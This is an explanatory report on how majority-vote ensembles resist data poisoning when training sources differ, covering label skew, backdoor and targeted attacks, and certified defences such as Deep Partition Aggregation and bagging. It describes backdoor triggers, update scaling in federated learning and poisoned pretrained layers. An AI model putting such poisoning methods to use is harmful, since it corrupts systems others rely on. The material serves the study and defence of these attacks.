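# Robustness of majority-vote ensembles when training data differ between sources and some are poisoned

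## Majority voting, differing data sources and poisoning: the basics

A majority-vote ensemble is a group of separately trained models that each predict a class for the same input. The class with the most votes becomes the joint prediction. Engineers have long used ensembles because separately trained models tend to make different mistakes, and a vote cancels some of them. When each model is trained on a different supplier's data, the vote also limits the harm that one dishonest supplier can do. How much it limits that harm depends on how much the honest suppliers' data have in common.

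Suppose ten clothing retailers want to sort photographs of garments into ten classes, such as T-shirts, trousers, pullovers and coats, but will not share their photographs with each other. Each retailer trains a model on its own photographs, and the ten models vote on every new photograph. This set-up closely resembles an experiment in *SafeNet* (Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea, 2022), which divided Fashion-MNIST, a public collection of small clothing pictures, among ten data owners and let their models vote.

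### From one classifier to ten votes

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one class from a fixed list. Its training set consists of labelled examples, here photographs that someone has marked "coat" or "bag". Training adjusts the classifier's numerical parameters until its predictions match most of the labels. Each retailer is a source because it supplies one set of training data, and each trained classifier is a voter with one vote per photograph.

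Suppose four models predict "shirt" for a picture, three predict "coat" and three predict "pullover". Shirt wins with four votes out of ten. This is strictly a plurality, because the winner has fewer than half the votes, but it is usually still called a majority vote. If v_c(x) is the number of models that predict class c for input x, the ensemble returns the class with the largest v_c(x). The vote gap is the winner's count minus the runner-up's, here 4 − 3 = 1.

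Ten voters can also split five to five, so the ensemble needs a rule for ties. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura et al., 2026) gives a tied vote to the class that comes first in the numbering. The rule is arbitrary, but the same votes always produce the same answer. *Safeguarding Privacy* (2026), on detecting mind-wandering in online lessons, avoids ties with soft voting, which combines the probabilities each model assigns to the classes. Soft voting gives confident models more weight, which is useful, but an attacker can exploit this by submitting a model that is always certain.

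Majority voting improved accuracy in the 2022 experiments even without an attacker. On the clothing images, accuracy rose from 71.68% for a single owner's model to 83.26% for the ensemble.

### How sources differ

Ten retailers' collections of photographs differ by more than random sampling would explain. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) surveys federated learning, in which many parties train a model together without sharing their data. It classifies the differences between sources by which part of the data changes, and for a vote its categories reduce to four.

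The simplest way data sources can differ is in their mix of classes. For example, a shoe shop has thousands of sandals and no coats, and pictures of kangaroos come mainly from Australia and zoos. This difference is called label skew, and in this report "skew" on its own means label skew.

Sources can also differ in their inputs but not in how those inputs are labeled. For example, one retailer might photograph coats on hangers and another on people in the street. The survey's examples include handwriting with different slants and parked cars covered in snow in only some parts of the country. A single rule could still be right for every source, since the same picture would have the same label everywhere.

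This no longer holds when the sources use different labelling rules. If one retailer files a long knitted garment under "dress" and another under "pullover", their models will disagree about it no matter how much data each has. The vote then follows the most common convention, and a wide vote gap means only that most of the retailers share it.

Finally, sources differ in how much data they have. A shop with 500 photographs and a chain with 50,000 each get one vote, so the weakest model counts as much as the best.

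Real collections probably mix all of these. In experiments, researchers mostly study label skew alone, largely because they can easily create it by dividing any public dataset by label. Label skew is also easy to measure, whereas differences in the inputs are hard even to define precisely, as *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) points out. We can therefore learn little from results on label skew about a group of retailers who mainly disagree over what counts as a dress.

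### Imitating label skew with a Dirichlet distribution

Researchers can divide a dataset unevenly between sources by drawing each source's class mix at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which also lets them set how uneven the mixes are. Each draw is a list of shares that add up to one, such as 29% coats, 19% bags, 14% sandals and so on down to 1% dresses.

Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, set out the version that Chaudhari and colleagues later used. For each source, they draw class shares q from Dir(αp), where p is the overall class mix, and then fill the source with examples in those proportions. They made 100 sources of 500 images each from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A source's mix equals p on average for any α, but α controls how much individual sources differ from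 p. As α grows without limit, all sources approach the same mix, and as α approaches 0, each source holds one class, picked at random.

For ten equally common classes, each class's share of a source's data has mean 10% and standard deviation √(0.09/(α + 1)). The chance that two randomly chosen examples from one source belong to the same class is 0.1 + 0.9/(α + 1). These two formulas give the table's middle columns.

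| α | Standard deviation of a class's share | Chance that two examples share a class | A typical source with 500 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.9 points | 10% | About 50 of every class, give or take five |
| 10 | 9 points | 18% | Nearly 150 of the commonest class, about 5 of the rarest |
| 1 | 21 points | 55% | One class usually fills more than half; around half the classes are missing |
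| 0.1 | 29 points | 92% | Almost everything belongs to one class |

If ten sources each end up with one class chosen at random, as in the bottom row, some classes are picked more than once and others never. On average, 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, of the ten classes have no voter trained on them.

Chaudhari and colleagues treat α = 1000 as nearly identical data and α = 0.1 as extreme, and they use α = 10 as their default because they judge it realistic. The 2019 survey listed how to measure real differences between sources as an open question. A retailer would do better to count its own labels than to rely on a conventional α.

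The same α can also mean different things in different papers, so comparing two results requires checking the formula each one uses. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026) gives every class its own α, so with ten classes the total is ten times as large, and its "severe" setting of 0.5 would be 5 in the table's terms. An α of 0.1, which *Beyond Non-IID* (2026) uses for strong skew on CIFAR-10, corresponds to a 92% chance of a shared class under one convention and 55% under the other. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) instead divides each class among the sources by Dirichlet shares, which also gives the sources different amounts of data. The same paper describes a simpler method that gives every source a fixed number of classes, with no Dirichlet draw. Nakada and colleagues use a version of this method with two classes per source.

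### What poisoning is

Poisoning means tampering with training so that the finished model makes errors that suit the attacker. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) separates attacks that tamper only with training from attacks that also need access to the input at prediction time.

A targeted attack belongs to the first kind. The attacker picks a few inputs in advance, such as three catalogue photographs of a rival's new coat, and poisons the training data so that the model misclassifies those specific photographs. The attacker does not alter the photographs themselves.

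A backdoor attack needs a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a picture. The attacker adds training photographs that carry the square and labels them all "trousers". The model learns to connect the square with trousers, so anyone who puts the square on a photograph of a T-shirt gets the answer "trousers". The attacker does not have to choose beforehand which pictures will be misclassified, so a backdoor can affect more pictures than a targeted attack. Some researchers, including Nakada and colleagues, count backdoors as targeted attacks. Separate terms are clearer because a search for triggers will not find a targeted attack.

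Both can leave accuracy on ordinary photographs almost unchanged, so they are harder to notice than an untargeted attack, which lowers the model's accuracy overall.

Attackers with the same goal can differ in how much they control. The attacker with the least access is an outsider who adds poisoned samples to data that an honest organisation collects and then trains on in good faith, for example by putting doctored pictures on websites from which it gathers images. An attacker who controls a whole source chooses all its examples and labels, though the training may still follow the agreed procedure. An attacker who controls the submitted model has the most power, because they can skip the agreed training and submit any model, including one that no dataset would have produced.

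### One bad source, one vote

Suppose first that the ten retailers agree to pool their data and train a single model. Every photograph is then processed by the same parameters, which all ten sources helped to set. Nine honest sources do not prevent the tenth from planting a backdoor, because none of their photographs carries the white square and so nothing in their data contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned photographs. In experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, one poisoned owner among twenty was enough to create a backdoor that worked every time.

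Averaging models gives no better protection than pooling data. In ordinary federated learning, each source improves a copy of a shared model and sends the change to a server, which averages the changes. An attacker among ten sources can multiply its change by ten to offset the server's division by ten. If the honest changes are small, the shared model then ends up close to the one the attacker wanted. Nakada and colleagues combined this scaling with a backdoor in a simulation with 100 sources. One to three malicious sources raised the attack's success rate against a single shared model to nearly 100%.

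An attacker cannot gain influence over a majority vote by scaling up the submitted model, because each model adds one vote to one class, however strange it is. This holds for all three degrees of access, provided that each attacker controls only one voter. An attacker who registers three fake retailers has three votes, and doctored web pictures that four retailers collect can change four votes. If all ten organisations start from the same publicly available model and adjust only its last layers, tampering with that model affects every voter. Chaudhari and colleagues' guarantee for this arrangement holds only if the starting model is clean.

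Confining the poison to one vote does not fully protect the retailers, because one vote can still decide a close result. If nine honest models vote seven to two for "shirt" over "coat", a poisoned model that adds a vote for "coat" makes it seven to three, and "shirt" still wins. If the honest models split four, four and one, the poisoned model can decide which of the two tied labels wins. Poisoning does more damage when it changes a vote than when it adds one, because a model that switches from "shirt" to "coat" narrows the gap between them by two votes instead of one. The protection is therefore weakest on photographs where the honest models already disagree.

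Skew between sources can produce a tied vote even without an attacker. Nakada and colleagues give a small example with two voters, each a model that a group of sources trained together. One has seen only classes 0 and 1, and the other only classes 2 and 3. Neither has learned to distinguish class 1 from class 2, so for a picture of class 2 that resembles class 1, the first predicts 1, the second predicts 2, and the vote is tied.

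*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically for ensembles that average probabilities. Its bound on the extra error under attack depends on the fraction of corrupted models, how widely the models' outputs differ, and the margin between the two leading classes. An ensemble builder can do little about the first, and the other two depend largely on the data.

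Voting also lowers accuracy, because each model learns from only one source. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble of Chaudhari and colleagues reached 62.76%, against 65% for a model adjusted on the combined data. A loss of about two points seems small for the protection voting offers, though they measured it with moderate skew and a shared starting model.

### Where such votes are in use

The retailers' arrangement is a case of private collaborative learning, the setting for which Chaudhari and colleagues built SafeNet. Each owner trains a model locally, then splits it into encrypted shares among several servers. The servers count the votes jointly using secure multiparty computation, so none of them sees a whole model. The encryption keeps the models secret but doesn't stop an owner from submitting a poisoned one. To guard against poisoned models, SafeNet relies on the vote and on a check of each model's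 accuracy.

One-shot federated learning uses an ensemble for a different reason. Ordinary federated learning takes many rounds of messages, but in the one-shot kind, as *Federated Gaussian Mixture Models* (2025) describes it, every source sends its information only once. A server that has received finished models can combine their predictions. *Provable Sparse Inversion and Token Relabel Enhanced One-shot Federated Learning with ViTs* (2026) describes a common next step, in which the server uses the ensemble to train one final model on synthetic data. The public then queries only that model, so the limit of one vote per source no longer applies to its answers.

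Companies that already have trained models can skip joint training. In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which organisations keep their models private and combine encrypted predictions for each query. They assume that every participant follows the protocol and do not consider manipulated models.

Ensembles of language models, which put one question to several models and merge the answers, fit the retailers' case least well. Dhasade and colleagues place them in the same family as one-shot ensembles, and the two do combine outputs in similar ways. But makers of language models draw on much of the same public web text, so one doctored page may be in the training data of several voters. Counting models then overstates the number of independent sources.

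## Dividing the training data among the voting models

How the ensemble's builder divides the training data among the models determines how many votes an attacker can affect. Some divisions let each poisoned photograph affect only one vote but still let a retailer whose photographs are all poisoned affect all ten.

### Voting by source

When each data owner contributes one model, as in the SafeNet system of Chaudhari and colleagues, a retailer can change at most one vote, whether it has one doctored photograph or 50,000. The number of bad retailers therefore matters far more than the amount of bad data. The SafeNet team reports that this arrangement can in some cases withstand poison in around 30% of the training data, whereas ensembles that divide up one central dataset withstand only a small number of poisoned samples.

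Training each voter on a single source makes the voters weaker. There can be only as many voters as sources, and each voter is limited by the size and skew of its source's data. The team also tested data from 100 writers in EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer. A model trained on one writer's characters reached 54.05% accuracy, and the vote of all 100 models reached 79.19%.

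### Splitting pooled data by hash

An organisation that holds all the data in one place can divide it however it likes. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the data with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns a sample into a number. It adds up an image's pixel values, divides the sum by the number of parts and uses the remainder as the part number. With ten parts, an image whose pixel values add up to 48,217 goes to part 7. DPA then trains one model on each part, and the models vote.

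The part number has to depend on the sample alone. Suppose the organisation instead sorted 10,000 photographs and cut the list into ten blocks of 1,000. One new photograph at the top would push the last photograph of each block into the next, so all ten training sets would change, and possibly all ten votes. With the hash, adding or deleting a photograph changes one part. Altering a photograph can change two, because its new pixel sum may move it to another part.

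Training must also be repeatable. If two runs on the same part could produce different models, a vote might change even without poison in that part. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each part before training and fix its random seed. Each part has a different seed, which makes the models' outputs less correlated.

An attacker who knows the rule can choose which part each poisoned image falls into by adjusting a few pixels, so ten images can reach ten voters. The certificate therefore assumes that every poisoned sample changes a different vote. Moving a vote from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two, so the certificate can't guarantee any prediction against more poisoned samples than half the number of voters.

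The 2020 results were the first certificates for images against an attacker who may add or remove any training samples. At least half the test images were classified correctly and certified against more than 500 insertions or deletions on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and against nine on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Parts | Samples per part | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions certified for half the test images |
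|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None, as the vote gets fewer than half right |
| German traffic signs | 50 | About 780 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | About 390 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

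Nine images are less than 0.02% of CIFAR-10's training set. A certificate of that size is useful against an outsider who adds a few doctored images, but it offers almost no protection against a supplier who provides thousands of images.

In the table, going from 50 to 250 parts on CIFAR-10 raises the largest possible certificate from 25 changes to 125, but the median certificate falls from nine to five, because models trained on 200 images each make many more mistakes and their votes are more spread out. Smaller parts therefore help only against larger attacks. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) reran both settings in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*. Certified accuracy against ten changes was 46.44% with 50 parts and 44.31% with 250, while against 20 changes it was 19.36% with 50 parts and 34.01% with 250. A builder needs some idea of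 how much poison to expect before choosing the number of parts.

### Random subsamples and planned overlap

Bagging, short for bootstrap aggregating, is a much older method that trains each voting model on a random subsample drawn with replacement, so the same image can appear in several subsamples or in none. In *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) proved that ordinary bagging also provides a certified guarantee against data poisoning. They trained 1,000 models on 100 MNIST images each and reached a certified accuracy of 91.1% against 100 poisoned training images.

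If an attacker alters 100 of the 60,000 training images without adding or removing any, the chance that a subsample of 100 contains at least one altered image is 1 − (1 − 100/60,000)¹⁰⁰, or about 15.4%. In the worst case, the winning class loses 15.4 points of its vote share and the runner-up gains them, so a prediction survives if the winner leads by more than about 31 points.

Wang and colleagues prefer fixed parts to random ones. On CIFAR-10 they report certified accuracies for DPA of over 46% against 10 poisoned samples and about 34% against 20, while random subsampling is below 40% and 25%. Part of the difference may arise because DPA counts an altered image as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, while bagging counts it as one. On MNIST, Jia and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 91.1% for bagging against 100 altered images. DPA would need a certificate for 200 changes to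 cover the same attack, and its certified accuracy at that level is 86.45% with 1,200 parts. So fixed parts look better against added data, but not clearly better against altered data.

Random draws have two other drawbacks. The certificate relies on an estimate of the vote shares, so it has a small chance of being wrong, and the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows as a deployed system answers more queries. The number of models that train on each sample also varies by chance. In the MNIST experiment, an image lands in 1.7 of the 1,000 subsamples on average, but almost a fifth of the images land in none and a handful land in nine or more, so an attacker who learned the draw would tamper with that handful.

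In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) propose hash-based bagging, which assigns training data to models using hash functions instead of random draws. Their small example has six photographs and three models that need about three photographs each. One hash function splits the photographs into two halves, which train the first two models. A different hash function splits the same photographs again, and one of the new halves trains the third model. Each photograph therefore reaches at most two models, whereas with random draws it could reach all three. The builder can also choose the subset size and the number of models independently, which DPA doesn't allow because its subsets must add up to the whole dataset.

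Wang and colleagues' method, Finite Aggregation, plans the overlap to get a larger certificate from the same data. It cuts the data into k × d small pieces and sends each piece to d of k × d models. A poisoned sample still reaches one k-th of the votes, as it would with k separate parts, but the certificate is larger because it takes into account exactly which votes those are. With k = 3 and d = 3, for example, a poisoned photograph reaches three of nine models. If all three vote "shirt", the attacker can switch them to "coat" and narrow the gap by six votes. If one of them already votes "coat", the attacker can switch only two, which narrows the gap by four. DPA's certificate is calculated as if every poisoned sample were the worse case.

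On CIFAR-10 with k = 50 and d = 32, certified accuracy against ten changes rose from 46.44% to 50.31%, and accuracy without an attack stayed at about 70%. This required training 1,600 models instead of 50. A gain of less than four percentage points is not worth 32 times as much training unless each model takes very little compute to train.

All of these certified accuracies assume a worst-case adversary who can place the poison differently for every test image, whereas a real attacker poisons the data once. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate how many predictions a single set of poisoned samples can change at the same time, which gives a less pessimistic figure. The difference can be small. For one poisoned sample on CIFAR-10 with DPA's 50 parts, Wang and colleagues got 67.85% when they considered each image separately and 68.79% when they considered all the images together.

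### One model per group of sources

A builder can also group whole sources. *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) picks random groups of k sources out of n, trains one model per group by ordinary federated learning, and has the models vote. One malicious source may take over its group's model, so the certificate counts every group with a malicious source as compromised. With m malicious sources, the share of compromised groups is 1 − C(n−m, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources from n.

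Ten retailers could form 45 different pairs or 120 different groups of three. The formula gives the share of votes that bad retailers would reach in each case:

| Retailers per model | One bad retailer | Two bad retailers | Three bad retailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% | 53% |
| 3 | 30% | 53% | 71% |

An attacker who controls more than 50% of the votes can change any prediction. Training each model on data from a group of three retailers gives it a broader mix of garments, but two retailers with poisoned data are then enough to control the majority.

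The loss is more tolerable when there are many small sources. Cao and colleagues divided MNIST evenly among 1,000 simulated clients and trained 500 models, each on the data from a group of ten clients. Certified accuracy was 88% with 20 malicious clients. About 18% of all possible groups include at least one of them.

Chaudhari and colleagues compared the two approaches on their 100 EMNIST writers. Training one model per writer gave higher certified accuracy than training each model on a group of two or four writers. They limited the grouped ensemble to 100 models so that both ensembles would make predictions equally fast. This put the grouped ensemble at a disadvantage because its certificate depends on an estimate from sampled groups. Even if all 100 sampled models agree, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that models trained on at least 93% of all possible groups would agree.

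*FLCert* (2022), a later version of the grouping method, adds an option that puts each source in exactly one group. If the ten retailers form five fixed pairs, a bad retailer can affect only one of the five votes, and the builder trains five models instead of 45.

### Ten retailers, one of them poisoned

Suppose each of the ten retailers supplies 1,000 photographs and one retailer's photographs are all poisoned. If every retailer trains its own model on its own photographs, nine of the ten voting models are trained without any poisoned photographs.

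If the retailers pool their 10,000 photographs and hash them into ten parts, each part receives about 100 poisoned photographs, give or take ten. The chance that any part receives none is negligible. In their backdoor experiments, Chaudhari and colleagues found that 100 poisoned samples were enough to corrupt a model, so the bad retailer could plausibly plant its white-square backdoor in all ten models and control every vote.

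Dividing the training data into more parts won't fix the hashed ensemble, because each voter would have too few photographs to learn from. A certificate against 1,000 inserted photographs needs at least 2,000 voters, even if they all agree. Each voter would then have only five photographs from which to learn ten kinds of garment.

| How the builder divides the 10,000 photographs | Voters | Votes one added photograph can reach | Votes the bad retailer can reach | What each voter learns from |
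|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model per retailer | 10 | 1 | 1 | One retailer's mix of classes |
| Ten hashed parts (DPA) | 10 | 1 | 10 | Roughly the overall mix |
| Random subsamples of 1,000 (bagging) | 10 | About 1 on average, 10 at worst | 10 | Roughly the overall mix |
| Hash-based bagging with two hash functions | 20 | 2 | 20 | Roughly the overall mix |
| Finite Aggregation with k = 10, d = 4 | 40 | 4 | 40 | Roughly the overall mix |
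| Every group of three retailers | 120 | 36 | 36 | Three retailers' mix of classes |

Hashing has an advantage in the last column. If one retailer sells only shoes, a model trained only on its data will label every coat as some kind of shoe. Hashed parts contain coats in about the same proportion as the whole pool, so the models trained on unpoisoned parts agree more often and the vote gaps are wider.

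Hashing the pooled data also limits some outside attacks better than training one model per retailer. If four retailers download the same doctored web picture and each trains its own model, the picture can affect four votes. In the pooled dataset, the four identical copies have the same pixel sum, so they go to the same part and can affect only one vote. A careful attacker would change a few pixels in each copy to avoid this.

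The builder therefore has to decide who the likely attacker is. Hashing suits data from thousands of anonymous contributors who each supply a handful of samples. If the data come from ten named suppliers, any of which might be compromised, only a division that keeps each supplier's data together offers much protection, and the builder has to accept the resulting skew.

### How small a part can be

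*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) proposes a theoretical limit on the trade-off between the number of parts and their size. For a given input, let n be the smallest number of clean samples from which the best possible learning method usually predicts that input correctly. The conjecture is that, with a training set of N samples, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned samples. It assumes an attacker who can add and remove samples and knows what clean data look like.

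If a learner needs n samples to learn the task, and one in every n samples is poisoned, then the n samples it draws will include one poisoned sample on average.

N/n is also the number of parts of size n that fit into the dataset. If parts of that size give the right class a clear lead, DPA tolerates a fixed fraction of N/n poisoned samples, so it would be optimal up to a constant. For example, splitting 50,000 samples into parts of 1,000 gives 50 voters. A lead of 40 percentage points is then 20 votes, and overturning it takes about ten poisoned samples. The conjecture thus suggests using the smallest parts that still let the models classify the input correctly, since larger parts mean fewer votes and even smaller ones produce votes that are close to guesses.

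This rule can't give one ideal number of parts for a whole dataset, because n differs between inputs. Wang and colleagues point out that a handwritten 1 is easier to learn than a 6, 8 or 9, so it should tolerate more poison.

A learning method that needs less data should allow more parts and a larger certificate. The same researchers tested this by training with a richer set of automatic image alterations. On CIFAR-10, the models then reached their old accuracy with half the data. With correspondingly more parts, DPA tolerated roughly twice as many poisoned samples at similar certified accuracy, and more than three times as many on the traffic signs. For a builder who pools data, this seems more worthwhile than training the extra models of Finite Aggregation.

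The conjecture has not been proven in general, though Wang and colleagues proved it for a few simplified problems, such as one in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. Because its constant is unknown, no one can use it to calculate a limit for real photographs.

Voting by source can do better than N/n without contradicting the conjecture, because the conjecture assumes an attacker who can change samples anywhere in the pool, while a bad retailer can't change the other nine retailers' photographs.

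### Data whose items depend on one another

Photographs are separate items, so moving one into a different part leaves the others unchanged. In a graph, such as a network of scientific papers that cite each other, a model classifies each item based partly on its neighbours. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that the certificate holds even when items aren't independent, as long as the part to which each label or link is assigned doesn't depend on anything else the attacker can change.

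They assume that the items' own features, such as the words in each paper, are clean, and give them to every voter. They divide only the data an attacker might poison, the labels and links, among the voters. They assign each label by hashing the features of its item, so a false label goes to the same voter as the true one would and can affect only one vote. They assign each link by hashing the features of the two items it connects, regardless of their order. Adding or deleting a link can therefore affect only one vote, and redirecting a link can affect two.

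Simple partitioning satisfies the certificate's conditions but produces poor models, because graphs have few labels and links to divide. On Cora-ML, a standard citation network with seven classes, 281 parts leave each voting model with four labels on average. With only 80 parts, the ensemble's accuracy is close to 40%, compared with about 79% for one model trained on the whole graph. Dividing the links causes a similar problem, since beyond about 50 parts hardly any items in a part remain connected. On this network, the vote then does worse than a model that ignores links, which false links cannot affect.

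Gosch and colleagues let each voter fill in the labels or links it lacks. A voter spreads its few labels along the links to neighbouring items, trains on the result, and adds its most confident predictions as further labels. To replace missing links, it connects items that it predicts belong to the same class. Each voter uses only its own share of the labels or links, so poison in one share can't affect the other voters. Accuracy typically recovers to between 70% and 80%, and certified robustness increases with it.

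The method works only where linked items tend to share a class, and generating links takes a lot of computation on large graphs. Its certificates are stated in terms of the number of altered labels and links rather than the number of people who supply them. An account that adds 100 false links can therefore affect up to 100 votes, as a bad retailer can in a hashed pool.

### Components that every voter shares

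Voters trained on separate data are still not independent if they share other components. There are nevertheless good reasons to start every voter from the same model, pretrained on other data. In Chaudhari and colleagues' test on clothing images, ten separate models took about eight times as long as one to make a prediction. When the ten shared all but their last layer, they took only 1.62 times as long, because the shared layers ran only once. Jia and colleagues found that starting from a pretrained model also significantly raised bagging's certified accuracy.

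The largest gain appears in a variant of DPA that protects only against false labels. Levine and Feizi train a shared set of layers on all the images without their labels, then train a small classifier on the labels in each part. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, accuracy rises from 44.52% to 89.02%, and half the test images are certified against 392 false labels. Gosch and colleagues cite this figure as evidence that image datasets are large enough to divide into 1,000 parts, but it depends on the shared layers and on the images being clean. An attacker who could add images as well as change labels could affect all 1,000 voters through the layers they share.

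A tampered pretrained model could defeat the retailers' vote in the same way. Suppose its frozen layers turn any picture with a white square into the same internal numbers as a picture of trousers. Each retailer then trains its last layer on clean photographs and correctly learns to label those numbers "trousers". When shown a T-shirt with a white square, all ten models vote "trousers". The vote gap is as large as possible, so the usual calculation certifies the prediction against four poisoned retailers, even though the attacker chose that prediction.

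Shared upstream data can have the same effect even when the voters share no model. If eight retailers import a manufacturer's catalogue photographs, the manufacturer can reach eight votes. A labelling company that several retailers hire can likewise reach all of their votes. A builder should therefore trace each voter's data, labels and starting model back to their suppliers, and count each supplier as a source that reaches every voter it serves. Using several pretrained models limits how many votes one tampered model can reach. If no more than three of the ten retailers start from the same model, that limit is three, provided that the pretrained models don't come from the same poisoned data.

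## Measuring how far models from different sources agree

If all of a retailer's photographs go to the same model, a poisoned retailer can corrupt only one vote. But the unpoisoned models then learn from different mixes of garments and agree less often. Before relying on such a vote, a builder needs to know how much agreement falls and on which photographs.

### Why label skew splits the vote

A classifier learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. Let q_i(c) be the share of class c in the data of source i, and let p(x | c) be the probability of photograph x among all photographs of class c. A model that has learned its source's data perfectly then gives class c the probability

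P_i(c | x) = p(x | c) q_i(c) / Σ_k p(x | k) q_i(k).

A blurred photograph might fit "shirt" and "coat" equally well and no other class. If 40% of a retailer's stock is coats and 10% is shirts, its model will give the photograph an 80% chance of being a coat. If another retailer has those shares reversed, its model will give a 20% chance. The two models will vote differently, although each probability is correct for that retailer's stock.

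If a retailer has no bags, q_i(bag) is zero, and its model assigns zero probability to "bag" even when the photograph clearly shows one. During training, each example raises the score of its own class and lowers the scores of all the others, so the score of a class without examples only goes down.

*Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) shows the effect in copies of a shared model that were trained further on skewed data. Compared with the shared model, each copy was more accurate on its source's common classes and far less accurate on its rare ones, and its accuracy on classes missing from its data dropped almost to zero. Guo, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vacant Classes in Label-Skewed Federated Learning*, found the same pattern on CIFAR-10. One source's model often labelled birds, dogs and frogs, which were rare in its data, as aeroplanes,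 deer and ships, which were common, even though its training included a correction for the class mix. The correction weights each class by its share of the data, so a missing class gets a weight of zero.

All these models started from one that could already recognise every class. A model that a retailer trains from scratch starts without that ability, so it should hardly ever predict a class missing from the retailer's data.

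Suppose three of the ten retailers sell bags. When shown a bag, their three models vote "bag" and the other seven have to vote for something else. If no more than two of the seven pick the same wrong class, "bag" still wins. If four of the seven belong to shoe shops and all vote "ankle boot", "bag" loses. *CALM* (Ying and Tian, 2026), which presents a method for models to learn from each other's predictions, describes such a group as "a few informed opinions and many guesses" and warns that models with similar skew can agree confidently on the wrong class.

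### Differences in inputs, labelling and amount

When sources differ in their inputs, as with handwriting, a model trained on one person's writing may misread another's. The models therefore disagree mostly on inputs from particular sources, rather than on particular classes. Training each voting model on more styles should reduce this disagreement, because people label a given letter the same way however it is written.

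More data doesn't settle disagreements over labelling rules, because each model only learns its own retailer's rule more precisely from the extra photographs. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues studied a medical version of this problem in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020). They trained models on four collections of chest X-rays, over 200,000 images in all, labelled by different clinicians or software. For some findings, two models both performed well but still disagreed with each other.

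The labels were inconsistent. Three experts who re-read a set of the images did not all agree on "airspace opacity" in 10% of cases. When other groups relabelled images from one collection for pneumonia, their labels matched the original positive labels with an F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, as low as 10%. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the labels differ between collections more than the images do. Their evidence is partly indirect, since the hospitals also differ in patients and equipment. A group of retailers could check for labelling differences more directly if each labelled the same 100 photographs before training.

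Differences in the amount of data mostly add noise. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) estimates training noise at roughly 1/√n for n local samples, which would make training ten times noisier for a shop with 500 photographs than for a chain with 50,000. The shop's model will tend to disagree with the others on all kinds of garment, and more photographs would reduce this disagreement. *Experimenting with Normalization Layers in Federated Learning on non-IID scenarios* (2023) reports that two earlier studies found unequal amounts of data did not harm jointly trained models. But joint training usually gives larger sources more weight, unlike a majority vote, so the finding may not apply to voting.

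### Four measures of agreement

Let m be the number of voters, n the number of test inputs, h_i(x) the class voter i predicts for input x, and v_c(x) the number of votes for class c on input x.

The disagreement rate between two voters is the share of inputs on which they predict different classes:

D_ij = (1/n) Σ_x 1[h_i(x) ≠ h_j(x)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The ensemble's disagreement rate D is the average over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs. It can also be calculated from the vote counts alone. On one input, the share of pairs that disagree is

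d(x) = 1 − Σ_c v_c(x)(v_c(x) − 1) / (m(m − 1)),

and D is the average of d(x) over the inputs. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, use a slightly different average, in which a voter can be paired with itself. With ten voters, their figure is a tenth lower.

The vote gap on an input x is g(x) = v_first(x) − v_second(x), the winner's votes minus the runner-up's. If the correct label is known, a builder can instead subtract the votes for the most popular wrong class from the votes for the correct one. Theisen and colleagues call this difference the margin and express it as a share of the voters. It is negative when the vote is wrong.

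Agreement conditional on error shows whether two voters make the same mistakes:

E_ij = (inputs on which both predict the same wrong class) / (inputs on which both are wrong).

With ten classes and evenly spread mistakes, two wrong voters would agree by chance 1/9 of the time, or about 11%. The measure is useless with only two classes, because two wrong voters always agree.

Agreement per class is the share of agreeing pairs, averaged over the n_c test inputs whose true class is c:

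A_c = (1/n_c) Σ_{x in class c} (1 − d(x)).

Two voters can agree often because both favour the same class. If each predicts "T-shirt" for 90% of photographs, they would be expected to agree on at least 81% by chance. Cohen and colleagues correct for this with Cohen's kappa (named after a different Cohen), κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

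### The same disagreement rate with different vote gaps

The table shows how two ensembles of ten voters might vote on the same four photographs. Ten voters form 45 pairs, so four photographs give 180 comparisons.

| Photograph | Votes in ensemble A | Disagreeing pairs in A | Vote gap in A | Votes in ensemble B | Disagreeing pairs in B | Vote gap in B |
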